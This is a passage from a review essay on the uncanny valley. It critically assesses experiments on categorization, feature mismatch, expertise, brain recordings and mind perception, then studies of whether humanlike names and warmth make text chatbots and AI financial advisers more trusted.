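The positions are more convincing, though they don't fully rule out confusion as a cause of unease. People generally like human faces more than robot faces, and this preference could hide some discomfort at the boundary, around 40. Even then, confusion would add only a little unease there, and something else would have to explain the valley at −24.

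MacDorman and Chattopadhyay reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by altering faces directly. Making a face's features less consistent in their realism made it eerier, but making the face harder to categorize did not. The eeriest pictures were also not the hardest to categorize. Together with the mouse-tracking results, these findings make it unlikely that categorization conflict is the main cause of the uncanny valley.

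### Features that clash or look wrong

Perceptual mismatch can explain why a face that is obviously a robot's might still be eerie. Two robots can be equally humanlike overall even if one has moderately humanlike features throughout and the other has realistic skin around camera lenses for eyes. The mismatch account gives a reason to find the second robot eerier, whereas the categorization account does not.

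Kätsyri and colleagues distinguish two forms of mismatch. In *inconsistent realism*, some features look human and others artificial. This should be unsettling whether the face has artificial eyes and human skin or human eyes and artificial skin. In *atypicality*, a feature departs from the human norm, such as hugely enlarged eyes. This should matter most on realistic faces, because viewers have learned what real people look like but have no such standard for cartoons and robots.

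Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed 17 articles that met their criteria and found support for inconsistent realism in all four relevant studies and for atypicality in three of four. Neither of the two studies they counted as proper tests of the categorization account supported it. Seyama and Nagayama (2007) and MacDorman and colleagues (2009) varied the realism of the eyes separately from that of the rest of the face, and people reacted worst when the eyes and face differed most in realism. Enlarged eyes were most disturbing on the most realistic faces. Similarly, Mäkäräinen and colleagues (2014) found that exaggerated facial expressions looked stranger the more human the face was.

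One of Burleigh's studies, which used a rolled-back eye, was the exception on atypicality. Kätsyri and colleagues point out that such an eye may be disturbing on any face, including a cartoon's.

The four-out-of-four result is weaker evidence than it seems. One study paired faces with voices and used a single set of figures. Another used descriptions of machines and people instead of pictures. The other two concerned eyes, which may be a special case. The review also counted significant results instead of pooling effect sizes, and so few studies qualified that one or two more could have changed the conclusion.

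*Creepy cats and strange high houses* reports that in MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's 2016 study, halving the realism of only the eyes and mouth increased eeriness by 0.26 standard deviations, but halving the realism of the whole face increased it by 0.72. Making a whole face less real does not necessarily make its features inconsistent, so mismatch does not obviously explain the larger effect.

Some mismatches are also attractive. Make-up makes parts of a face look less real than the rest, yet people find women's faces substantially more attractive with it. Slightly enlarged eyes have the same effect. A complete theory would have to distinguish departures from the norm that repel people from those that appeal to them, and neither version of the mismatch explanation does so yet.

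Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, tested ambiguity and atypicality in the same experiment. They showed 72 people photographs of 60 robots and humans for 12 seconds each. Participants rated how eerie each one was and could press a button to make it disappear early. There were ten pictures of each of six kinds:

- typical robots and typical people
- robots with atypical features, such as Albert Hubo, which has a mechanical body and a very humanlike head
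- people with atypical features, such as bionic limbs
- robots that are easily mistaken for people, such as the android Geminoid DK
- people whose category was meant to be unclear, because they wore black contact lenses that covered the whole eye

Both atypical and ambiguous figures provoked aversion, and atypicality had the stronger effect. Participants' existing attitudes towards robots were unrelated to how averse they were, so a general dislike of robots does not explain the aversion well.

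This is the best evidence that ambiguity plays some part, but it does not fully separate ambiguity from atypicality. Completely black eyes are very atypical on a human face, yet few people would doubt that the wearer is human. Atypicality may therefore have caused some of the aversion that Strait and colleagues attribute to ambiguity.

### Nine kinds of theory and one set of pictures

There are many other theories. The unease might protect people from infection, warn them of a manipulative person, or steer them away from an unhealthy mate. Most experiments test only one or two such ideas, so in 2021 Diel and MacDorman compared the predictions of nine classes of theory. They asked 136 people online to rate 50 pictures of ten kinds.

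Many of the pictures used the Thatcher illusion, in which the eyes and mouth are turned upside down within an otherwise upright face. The result looks grotesque, but if the whole picture is turned upside down, most people can barely see anything wrong. The usual explanation is that people take in an upright face as a whole, including the exact spacing of its features, and that turning the face over disrupts this *configural processing*. Diel and MacDorman altered human and cat faces this way, and did the same to houses by inverting their doors and windows.

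The other pictures included human faces with distorted proportions, people with severe facial disfigurement, diseased body parts, and greebles, computer-generated objects that psychologists use because nobody has seen anything like them before. The table shows how much eerier people found each kind on a scale of 0 to 100, and whether three of the theories predicted the difference.

| Comparison | Difference in eeriness | Category uncertainty | Perceptual mismatch | Configural processing |
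|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered human faces and normal ones | 49.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered cat faces and normal ones | 30.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered houses and normal ones | 13.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra effect of altering humans rather than cats | 18.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Extra effect of altering cats rather than houses | 17.9 | No | No | Yes |
| Distorted human faces and normal ones | 55.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
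| Greebles and familiar things | 26.7 | No | No | No |
| Disfigured faces and normal ones | 52.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diseased body parts and normal faces | 41.5 | No | Yes | Yes |

Configural processing predicted eight of the nine differences, as did a version of atypicality in which odd features matter more on more humanlike things. Threat avoidance, which includes avoiding infection, predicted seven. General atypicality and two versions of perceptual mismatch each predicted six. Mate selection, avoidance of psychopaths and avoidance of novelty each predicted five. The general version of category uncertainty predicted only three, while a version that gives special weight to the boundaries between human and nonhuman and between living and nonliving predicted five.

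These scores unfairly favour broad theories over precise ones. All nine differences were statistically significant, so no theory lost a point for predicting a difference that was not found, and each theory's score is the number of differences it predicted. Diel and MacDorman acknowledge that the counts depend on which comparisons they chose.

Effects that a theory should have ruled out are more informative. If the unease had evolved for choosing a mate, altered cats and houses should not have been eerie. If it protected people from infection, altered cats might have been eerie, but altered houses still should not have been. Disfigured faces are unmistakably human, so doubt about whether they are human cannot explain why people found them eerie. Eeriness also increased from houses to cats to humans, which counts against any theory that predicts the same effect for all kinds of things. Only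 novelty avoidance predicted the result for greebles, although greebles were less eerie than five of the other kinds of picture.

Some theories hold that people find humanlike objects eerie because they feel empathy for something they know to be lifeless. Diel and MacDorman's tenth prediction was therefore that people with more empathy would give higher eeriness ratings. Scores on a 40-question empathy test had no significant relationship with the ratings, and the slight trend went the other way. This evidence is only indirect, because the test measured empathy in general and not empathy for the pictures.

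The experiment also included no robots, androids or computer-animated people. It shows that rearranging familiar things makes them eerie, but the uncanny valley might have a different cause, or several. The rating scales also ran from "dull" to "weird", "bland" to "creepy", and "routine" to "eerie", so any startling picture would have scored highly.

### A straight line instead of a valley

The increase from houses to cats to humans suggests a simpler theory. Perhaps people dislike departures from what is normal for any kind of thing, and dislike them more when they are expert at seeing that kind of thing. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, developed this into a statistical model. If *D* is how far a figure deviates from normal and *S* is how specialised people are in perceiving its category, then:

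uncanniness = *a* + *bD* + *cS* + *eDS*

For any one category, *S* is fixed and uncanniness rises linearly with *D*. The slope is *b* + *eS*, so if *e* is positive, each additional flaw adds more uncanniness in a category that people know well.

An example with invented numbers shows how straight lines can produce a valley. Suppose that a normal mechanical robot has an uncanniness of 40 and that each unit of deviation adds 2. A normal human face starts at 10, but each unit adds 25. With two units of deviation each, the robot scores 44 and an android that people perceive as a human face scores 60. A real person with no deviation scores 10. In order of human likeness, the scores are 44, 60 and 10, which looks like an uncanny valley even though human likeness itself does not make anything eerie in this example.

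Diel and Lewis tested the model on 120 psychology students, using photographs of people, cartoons, drawings, computer-generated faces and robots. They moved the eyes and mouth of each face in steps and asked the students how uncanny the result was. To measure specialization, they used a memory test with upright and upside-down faces. They divided each student's accuracy for upside-down faces by their accuracy for upright ones and subtracted the result from 1. Someone who recognizes 80% of upright faces and 60% of upside-down ones would score 0.25. A high score means that turning faces upside down makes them much harder to recognize, a sign of expert configural processing.

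Turning the faces upside down made real faces and cartoons significantly harder to recognise, but not drawings, computer-generated faces or robots. As the model predicted, distortion increased uncanniness more for faces with a higher index. The full model explained 46% of the variation in uncanniness, compared with 43% for a cubic curve based on human likeness.

That comparison favors the straight lines because the 46% came from a model that also included the type of face and its human likeness. The cubic curve used less information. A model with only distortion, the index and their interaction explained 37%, less than the curve did. All three percentages include variation due to differences between individual participants and faces. Diel and Lewis had not preregistered the analysis either. Their experiment supports the idea that expertise makes people more sensitive to flaws, but it does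 not show that the simpler model fits better.

Other evidence also supports a role for expertise. In an earlier experiment, Diel and Lewis trained people to specialise in an unfamiliar category, and distorted examples then seemed more uncanny to them than undistorted ones. This evidence is useful because the researchers created the expertise themselves. Diel and Lewis also cite work in which people were more sensitive to distortion in familiar faces and in faces of their own ethnicity, which they had more practice seeing.

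The model's main attraction is that it would explain why the valley moves or disappears from one set of pictures to another. The shape of the curve would depend on how many flawed and flawless figures of each kind the researchers included. A set of well-made virtual faces might produce only a steady rise in liking, while a set of androids with poor skin and badly placed eyes would produce a deep valley. The model also covers eerie cats and houses, for which human likeness is not a very useful scale.

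Diel and Lewis's model does not easily explain where the valley falls in photographs of real robots. They expect it at high levels of human likeness, where people are most specialised. But the faces that people liked least in Mathur's study were still mainly mechanical, and almost everyone classified them as robots. If people have little expertise with robot faces, flaws in those faces should not matter much. The model could still work if a roughly humanlike robot is enough to engage people's expertise with human faces, but someone would have to test this with those robots.

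### What brain recordings can decide

Ratings show how people feel about a face, but not which mental process led to the feeling. Some researchers have therefore used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp and can time the brain's responses to within milliseconds.

In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025) recorded scalp voltages from 29 people as they looked at humans, androids and mechanical robots. Another 30 people saw bare faces, realistic silicone masks and Halloween masks. Average responses to androids and silicone masks did not differ convincingly from responses to real faces. The team then trained a computer program to tell from the pattern of voltages which kind of picture a person had seen. At its best, the program was right 62% of the time for androids and 76% for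 silicone masks, compared with 50% for guessing.

The program did best at two stages, about 100 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared and again at about 600 milliseconds. Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the early difference to simple visual properties such as contrast. They suggest the later difference may correspond to the feeling of unease, but they did not test whether it was stronger for pictures that people found eerier. Participants were also deciding whether each picture showed a real human face, so the later difference might reflect that decision.

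The ratings in the mask experiment bear more directly on the categorization account. Silicone masks were far harder to identify than Halloween masks, and so more ambiguous, but people rated them only slightly more uncanny, at 4.5 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Real faces scored 2.7. The comparison is imperfect because Halloween masks are often designed to be frightening.

Yamaguchi, Bautista and Daly (2026), in *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Uncanny Valley*, showed 32 people 50 of the robot faces from Mathur's collection and looked for brain signals that follow the whole curve. One signal did, the N400, a negative voltage that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a picture appears and tends to be larger when something violates a person's expectations. It was smaller for the robots at the first peak in liking, larger for those in the valley, and smaller again for the most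 humanlike ones.

This fits well with the mismatch account, in which a partly human face leads people to expect a human and artificial features then violate that expectation. Earlier work by Urgen and colleagues (2018) also supports the account. An android that moved mechanically produced a larger N400 than a person moving naturally or a mechanical-looking robot moving mechanically.

Two other signals instead peaked near the middle of the scale. They were the late positive potential, which researchers usually associate with emotional arousal, and theta waves over the front of the head, which they associate with mental control. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that these signals reflect the effort of dealing with an ambiguous face. People also liked the mid-scale faces least, so ambiguity may still contribute to the unease. However, participants never sorted the faces into robots and humans,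 so the study cannot show that the signals peaked at the category boundary.

A brain response can also vary with a face's realism without being related to eeriness. Schindler, Zell and colleagues (2017), in *Differential effects of face-realism and emotion on event-related brain potentials*, used faces at six levels from abstract to realistic. The N170, an early brain response to faces, was strongest for the most abstract and most realistic faces and weaker for those in between. This valley-shaped curve may only mean that the brain processes simple drawings and realistic faces differently. In the 2026 study, the N170 did not follow the curve for liking.

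Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), in *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, had 41 people rate faces that blended humans and robots. The uncanny valley effect was similar whether people saw a face for 50 milliseconds or three seconds. This shows that a glimpse is enough, but it doesn't rule out a conflict between categories, because the brain goes on processing a picture after it disappears and there would still be time for the conflict to arise.

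The N400 result is the most useful of these findings, but it cannot show which feature-based account is right, because clashing features, an atypical feature and a deviation from a well-learned pattern would all violate expectations. A face that first looks human and then turns out to be a robot might also violate them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary these factors independently while measuring the N400. For example, they could use pairs of faces that people find equally humanlike and equally easy to classify, but whose features match in one face and clash in the other.

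## Mind perception as an explanation of eeriness

The explanations so far concern how a figure looks. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed instead that a humanlike face is unnerving because it suggests that the machine can feel. People readily accept that a machine can plan and act (agency), but they expect it to be unable to feel (experience). Gray and Wegner think expressive eyes cause unease by violating that expectation.

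If Gray and Wegner are right, even a plain metal box should unnerve people who believe it can feel. People expect humans, unlike machines, to have feelings, so a person who seems unable to feel should be unnerving too. Their examples are psychopaths and philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings that behave like ordinary people but have no conscious experience.

### Three small experiments

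Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, while others saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible. Participants then rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

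The average unease rating was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. The face also raised ratings of Kaspar's capacity to feel pain and fear, from 1.30 to 1.71, but not ratings of its capacity for planning and self-control. People who thought Kaspar could feel more were more uneasy, but how much planning and self-control they credited it with made no difference to their unease.

Those results are correlational, so the cause could run the other way. Finding Kaspar creepy might lead someone to suspect that it has a mind. The unease was also mild, since even the face scored closer to "not at all" than to the middle of the scale. The experimenters knew which video each person was watching, so they could have influenced the answers.

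The other two experiments changed people's beliefs directly. In one, 45 people read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". It was either an ordinary but very powerful computer, one that could plan and act independently, or one that felt hunger, fear and other emotions. In the other, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, that he could not plan or set goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. These are the average ratings of unease, again from 1 to 5:

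| | Ordinary | Agency changed | Experience changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that gains a capacity | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man who lacks a capacity | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

The supercomputer result is more important for the uncanny valley. Participants saw no face, so clashing features cannot explain why a computer with feelings disturbed them.

But each group had only about 15 people, and the description may have frightened people for other reasons. A powerful computer that feels hunger and fear has motives of its own, and people may worry about what it will do. Gray and Wegner did not test a computer that feels contentment. "Uneasy" and "unnerved" describe that worry as well as they describe eeriness, and most later studies of this idea have used the same three words.

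The expectation itself is also puzzling. Gray and Wegner asked 28 other people how well words for agency and experience describe typical humans and typical computers. The gap between humans and computers was about the same for both, though one might expect it to be wider for experience. Gray and Wegner infer that people's gut expectations differ from their stated ones. This is possible, and they cite earlier work in which people did see a large gap in experience between humans and robots. But part of their evidence for the gut expectations is the same unease that they use those expectations to explain.

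Perceived feeling also cannot explain every case of eeriness. Gray and Wegner cite a study that found an uncanny valley in monkeys, which they take as a sign that mind perception is not always the cause. People also found the altered houses in Diel and MacDorman's experiment eerie, though few are likely to have thought the houses had feelings.

### Giving a face a mind and taking it away

People attribute feelings to pets and cartoon characters without finding them eerie. *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception* (Wang, Cheong and colleagues, 2020) raises this as an objection to Gray and Wegner. The objection is stronger for cartoons than for pets, since people expect a dog to have feelings.

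Wang and colleagues' own explanation, the dehumanization hypothesis, reverses the order of events. The brain detects a face within about a tenth of a second, and people tend to assume that a face has a mind behind it. After about four tenths of a second, they can tell that an android's face is artificial, and they attribute less of a mind to it. The hypothesis links the eerie feeling to this change. On this account, an android would disturb people for much the same reason as the man who could not feel, because it seems to lack part of the mind they expected.

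To test this, they showed 58 students 57 faces of humans, androids and mechanical robots. The students saw all the faces for 100 milliseconds each, then for 500, then for 1,000, and each time rated how alive every face looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating for androids fell from 3.14 at 100 milliseconds to 2.44 at 500 and 2.37 at 1,000. Human faces stayed at around 5 and mechanical ones at around 1.1.

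Wang and colleagues count this against Gray and Wegner's theory, which they read as predicting that an android should seem more alive the longer people look at it. Gray and Wegner never made that prediction. They compared robots that looked different and made no claim about the first half-second of looking. Seeming alive is also not quite the same as seeming able to feel. Even at the shortest exposure, androids scored almost two points below humans, so people had doubts about them from the start.

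The fixed order is also a problem because the students had already seen each face once before they saw it for 500 milliseconds. The fall may be due partly to this repetition rather than the longer exposure.

In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues tried to interrupt viewers' tendency to stop attributing a mind to androids. They showed each face intact for 100 milliseconds and then switched to a filtered version, which kept only fine detail for 22 students and only coarse patterns of light and dark for another 22. With the filters, androids no longer seemed to become less alive over time. People also found them less uncanny, by 0.40 points on a six-point scale with the fine-detail filter and 0.24 with the coarse-pattern filter.

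However, ratings in the 100-millisecond rounds differed between the ordinary and filtered conditions, even though no filters were used in those rounds. In the first group, androids scored 3.46 in the ordinary condition and 2.69 in the filtered one, and the second group showed a similar difference. Most of the expected fall had therefore happened before any filter was applied, probably because the students already knew the faces from the ordinary condition.

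The drop in uncanniness for android faces is harder to dismiss, because human and mechanical faces showed no significant drop. But blurring an android face or reducing it to outlines also hides the features that clash, so perceptual mismatch would predict the same result. Wang and colleagues accept that the two accounts are compatible, and say it remains unclear how no longer perceiving a mind in a face would produce an eerie feeling.

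### Telling people that a robot cannot feel

The two theories seem to imply different reactions to learning that a robot has no feelings. On Gray and Wegner's account, people should feel less uneasy, because the robot no longer violates their expectations. If a face is eerie because people deny it a mind, learning this should leave the eeriness unchanged or increase it.

Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021) tested this in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*. They showed 782 Americans a video of the robot Kaspar with either its humanlike face or a mechanical appearance. Half the participants first read that robots cannot feel love, pain or pleasure and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits". Reading this lowered unease about the humanlike version from 2.90 to 2.27 on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly change unease about the mechanical version.

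They then repeated the experiment at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, where robots check guests in. A research assistant greeted 349 Japanese guests at the door and gave half of them a similar message about the robots. Among guests who dealt with a humanoid receptionist, unease averaged 3.14 with the message and 3.93 without it. The message again made no difference for the non-humanoid robot, and it did not affect guests' satisfaction. Unlike most uncanny valley studies, this one used actual robots.

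The results favour Gray and Wegner's account but do not rule out Wang's. Participants got the message before they saw the robot, so they may never have attributed a mind to it, in which case they had no attribution to withdraw.

A separate survey by Yam and colleagues provides weaker evidence. Among 299 Americans, those who more readily dehumanize other people were less unnerved by Kaspar. But the questionnaire measured dehumanization with statements such as "Some people deserve to be treated like animals", and people who agree with that may be harder to disturb in general. Dehumanization scores were also only weakly related to how much feeling participants saw in the robot (a correlation of −0.13).

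The two experiments also give a rough estimate of how much perceived feeling matters. Without the message, Americans found the humanlike Kaspar about 1.06 points more unnerving than the mechanical one. In Yam and colleagues' statistical model, differences in perceived feeling accounted for only 0.14 points of that, or about an eighth. In the hotel the share was larger, 0.40 points out of about 0.90. Something else about the robots must explain the rest of the gap, and their appearance is the obvious candidate.

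The same model leaves most of the message's effect unexplained. Online, the message lowered ratings of the humanlike Kaspar's capacity to feel by 0.81 points. Each additional point of perceived feeling went with about 0.26 points more unease, so this reduction accounts for roughly 0.2 of the 0.63-point improvement. Yam and colleagues concede that such a heavy-handed message may have pushed people towards the answers the researchers wanted. The message could also have made the robot easier to classify, or reassured people that it was harmless.

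MacDorman came to a similar view in 2024, after a meta-regression (a meta-analysis of what explains the differences between experiments) and a new experiment on humanizing and dehumanizing. He concluded that attributing a mind is not the main cause of the uncanny valley, but that it can strengthen or weaken a reaction triggered by appearance. This fits the finding that the message reduced hotel guests' unease only if the robot looked human, but not the finding for the Delta-Cray supercomputer, which had no humanlike appearance to trigger a reaction.

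### The uncanny valley of mind

The supercomputer's eeriness may be a different phenomenon. In 2017, Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler proposed an "uncanny valley of mind", in which people become averse to machines whose mental abilities seem too human, regardless of how the machines look.

In their experiment, 92 people put on virtual reality headsets and watched two digital characters have an emotional, empathic conversation. Everyone saw the same recorded scene, but participants differed in whether they believed that people or computers controlled the characters, and in whether they believed the conversation was scripted or spontaneous. The characters were eeriest to those who took them for autonomous artificial intelligences. Ratings of how human and how attractive the characters looked did not differ significantly between the groups. Because every group watched the same scene, the characters'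 appearance cannot explain the difference in eeriness.

Later studies have mostly used written descriptions. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024), participants read about a robot called Ellix. One version of Ellix could think and feel, and the other was a programmed tool that only followed instructions. Among 391 German speakers, eeriness averaged 3.38 for the robot with a mind and 1.91 for the tool, on a seven-point scale. Among 617 Americans, the averages were 3.78 and 2.40. The differences were 0.98 and 0.74 standard deviations, and Grundke and colleagues calculated a similar difference of 1.08 from an experiment that Appel and others published in 2020.

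The effect is large and it replicates, at least when people read about a robot. It is less clear whether the robot's capacity to feel causes the effect. The Ellix with a mind had agency as well as experience and acted independently, whereas the tool did as it was told, so readers may have been uneasy about losing control of the robot rather than about its emotions. Appel's experiment is closer to Gray and Wegner's claim because it compared a tool with a robot that could feel.

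Machines can also be eerie because of what they find out about people. In earlier experiments with 335 and 536 participants, Grundke's team found that robots able to detect thoughts were eerier than robots able to detect emotions. A robot can detect thoughts without feeling anything itself, and the obvious explanation is that people do not want a machine to read their minds.

Calling this effect a "valley" goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the experiments compare only a machine with a mind to one without. Grundke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people would warm to machines with even more advanced minds.

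*Perceiving Artificial Agents* (Ratajczyk, 2025), a doctoral thesis, poses a more serious challenge. It reports a virtual reality study that varied appearance and mind separately. Participants met a character that looked like either a robot or a human, and believed that either an AI or another person was behind it. They found the robot-looking character eerier. Their belief about who was behind the character had no reliable effect on eeriness on its own, but the combination of appearance and supposed mind did affect how likeable they found the character, as well as their heart rate and skin conductance.

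This finding does not necessarily contradict Stein and Ohler. Their characters were eeriest when people thought that an AI was showing empathy of its own accord. Being told that a character is an AI may not be enough to make it eerie, because most people do not assume that an AI has feelings. But the finding does suggest that when people can react to both a character's body and their beliefs about it, the body matters more.

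### Who finds it eerie, and whether it lasts

Stein and MacDorman (2024), in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, apply the idea to systems such as ChatGPT. They point to threatened human distinctiveness as an explanation: people regard emotion, empathy and creativity as what sets humans apart, and dislike seeing a machine appear to have them. Unlike Gray and Wegner's account, this explanation implies that a machine that reasons or writes well should also disturb people, even if it shows no sign of feeling.

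The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In another of Ratajczyk's experiments, people with stronger beliefs in human uniqueness found the most uncanny of four virtual characters eerier. Grundke and colleagues expected religious people to react especially badly to a robot with a mind, since monotheistic religions tend to give humans a special place in creation, but religious people did not do so in either country. More religious Germans found both versions of Ellix somewhat eerier, while religiosity made no difference among the Americans.

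Attitudes to technology mattered more. In the German-speaking sample, people with little interest in technology rated the robot with a mind 2.00 points eerier than the tool, while enthusiasts rated it only 0.97 points eerier. The American figures were 1.67 and 1.00. Enthusiasts were still clearly more uneasy about the robot with a mind than about the tool. People who already disliked robots also reacted more strongly.

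A tendency to anthropomorphise had no clear effect on reactions to Ellix. If anything, the robot's mind bothered people with this tendency slightly less, though the difference fell just short of significance in the American sample. In the survey by Yam and colleagues, however, such people were more unnerved by Kaspar. Both results could be true, because someone who readily sees minds in things would see more feeling in Kaspar's face but be less surprised to read that a robot has a mind.

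None of these experiments can show whether people who talk with a language model every day still find apparent feeling eerie, because their participants only read a paragraph, watched a short scene or dealt briefly with a robot. Regular users of a chatbot often see it express sympathy or enthusiasm, and may have stopped noticing. Gray and Wegner predicted in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving. But they also suggested that people are comfortable with agency in machines partly because they are used to it, and the same could become true of feeling.

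Their theory also gives a reason to doubt this. Gray and Wegner think people see a lack of feeling as essential to machines, and beliefs of that kind tend to survive changes in appearance. To test this, researchers could follow new users for several months, giving one group a chatbot that expresses feelings and another an equally capable one that does not. If the unease comes from novelty, it should fade in the first group, but if it comes from a fixed belief about machines, it should return whenever a user starts to suspect that the feelings are real.

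## Names, tone and warmth in text assistants

Most AI assistants communicate in text and have no face or body for users to find eerie, but developers can still give them a first name, a chatty style and signs of concern for the user. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested such cues in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, in which 3,500 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The cues made the chatbot seem more human, but people did not trust it with more money.

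### What makes a chatbot seem human

In the first of two studies, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for four or five minutes in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from claiming to be human or to have feelings. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

Fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness when the researchers asked them to say in their own words what, if anything, had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, and just under a quarter each mentioned how well the chatbot understood their point of view and how quickly it replied.

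Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that the rating scale led people to agree with an idea they would not have raised themselves. That may be right, but the open question asked for "something specific" about the chatbot, and a slow reply is much easier to observe than a lack of consciousness. Someone could think the chatbot was conscious and still mention only its speed. The percentages are also rough. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and when two of the researchers sorted 100 people's answers by hand, they often disagreed. Still, sorting errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 32% to 0.5%.

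### Trust with money at stake

The second study used these answers to build four versions of the chatbot, and 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of them. The versions differed in two ways:

- **Surface design.** The humanlike design had a first name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a picture of a person, slang, emojis, replies of varying length and a delay before each reply. The machinelike design had a picture of a robot and replied quickly in a neutral style.
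- **Sociability.** The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale, the humanlike design alone raised perceived human likeness by 0.20, sociability alone raised it by 0.18, and the two together raised it by 0.39. These effects are modest, perhaps partly because even the plainest version wrote as fluently as the others. In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot 0.69 points more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. The cues did not significantly change how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

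The researchers measured trust with ratings and with a trust game that works like Mathur and Reichling's investment game with robot faces. Participants started with 100 points, which were worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Participants kept the points they hadn't sent, plus whatever the chatbot returned.

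Someone who sends 60 of 100 points keeps 40, and the chatbot receives triple the amount sent, or 180. If the chatbot returns 90, the participant finishes with 130, but if it returns nothing, they finish with 40. Sending points pays off only when the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives. Participants can lose money by sending points but not by giving a high trust rating, so the amount sent shows how far they will depend on the chatbot when money is at stake.

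People sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (*p* = 0.97). About 600 people played against each version, and a further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either. People did send more messages to the most humanlike version, by 0.25 standard deviations, but this may partly be because the chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to.

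The game tests only whether people expect the chatbot to share, which is one kind of trust. A person could send it nothing and still believe its cooking advice. The researchers also told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximize its own points. A player with that goal has no reason to return anything in a one-round game, so this warning may have outweighed any effect of a friendly name. The result is therefore solid for the game but weaker evidence of whether people trust a chatbot's advice.

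### Brazil and Japan

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that the overall result hides cultural differences. Humanlike cues raised self-reported trust among Brazilians, who also became more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to want to use it again. In Japan, the humanlike surface design without the added sociability lowered all three measures. The researchers suggest that Japanese users are familiar with humanlike machines and so may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

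The cues did not significantly increase perceived human likeness in Japan, so a simpler possible explanation is that people there just disliked slang and emojis from a stranger.

The contrast may also be partly due to chance. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If the cues had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be significant at the usual 5% level. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about any one country, but they still make cultural difference a main conclusion.

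The team wrote an analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem kept them from registering it before data collection began. All four researchers worked at Google during the project, although they say the company had no part in the design or analysis. A stronger reason for caution is that the conversations were short and about harmless topics, and people had little reason to care whether the chatbot was right. Someone asking about an illness or their savings might respond differently to the same cues.

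### A name on a financial adviser

An experiment on financial advice did find an effect from a name alone. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes four studies by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In the first, 301 people in relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier fund and a safer one. Either their partner or an automated adviser then recommended the other fund. People were more willing to switch when the advice came from their partner.

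The second study, with 298 people, added an automated adviser called Alex. People were about as willing to take advice from Alex as from their partner, and they trusted both more than an adviser with no name. The main reason seemed to be affective trust (the feeling that an adviser cares about them) rather than cognitive trust (confidence in an adviser's competence).

It would be surprising if a name made a machine equal to a partner in people's eyes. With about 100 people per group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference between Alex and the partner. Participants also risked no money of their own. Because there was no right choice between the two funds, the study cannot show whether the name led anyone to a worse decision.

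In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 1,256 people to a financial adviser chatbot they could talk to. The chatbot was called "David" or "bot#156", had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, and used a friendly or procedural style. The friendly style raised perceived human likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photo raised it by 0.20. The name made almost no difference (3.86 compared with 3.85). None of the cues significantly changed cognitive or affective trust, alone or in combination.

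The two results may differ because of how much else people knew about the adviser. Almost nothing but the name sets Alex apart from the other automated adviser in a written scenario, whereas people in a conversation can also judge the adviser by what it writes, and a name adds little to that. If so, Reani and colleagues' result is the better guide to real assistants, even though their chatbot suggested what users should ask at each step.

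### Why a correlation with trust can mislead

Although the cues Reani and colleagues tested did not change trust, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike trusted it more. Perceived human likeness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust. Many studies report similar correlations, but these do not show that making an assistant more humanlike will make people trust it more.

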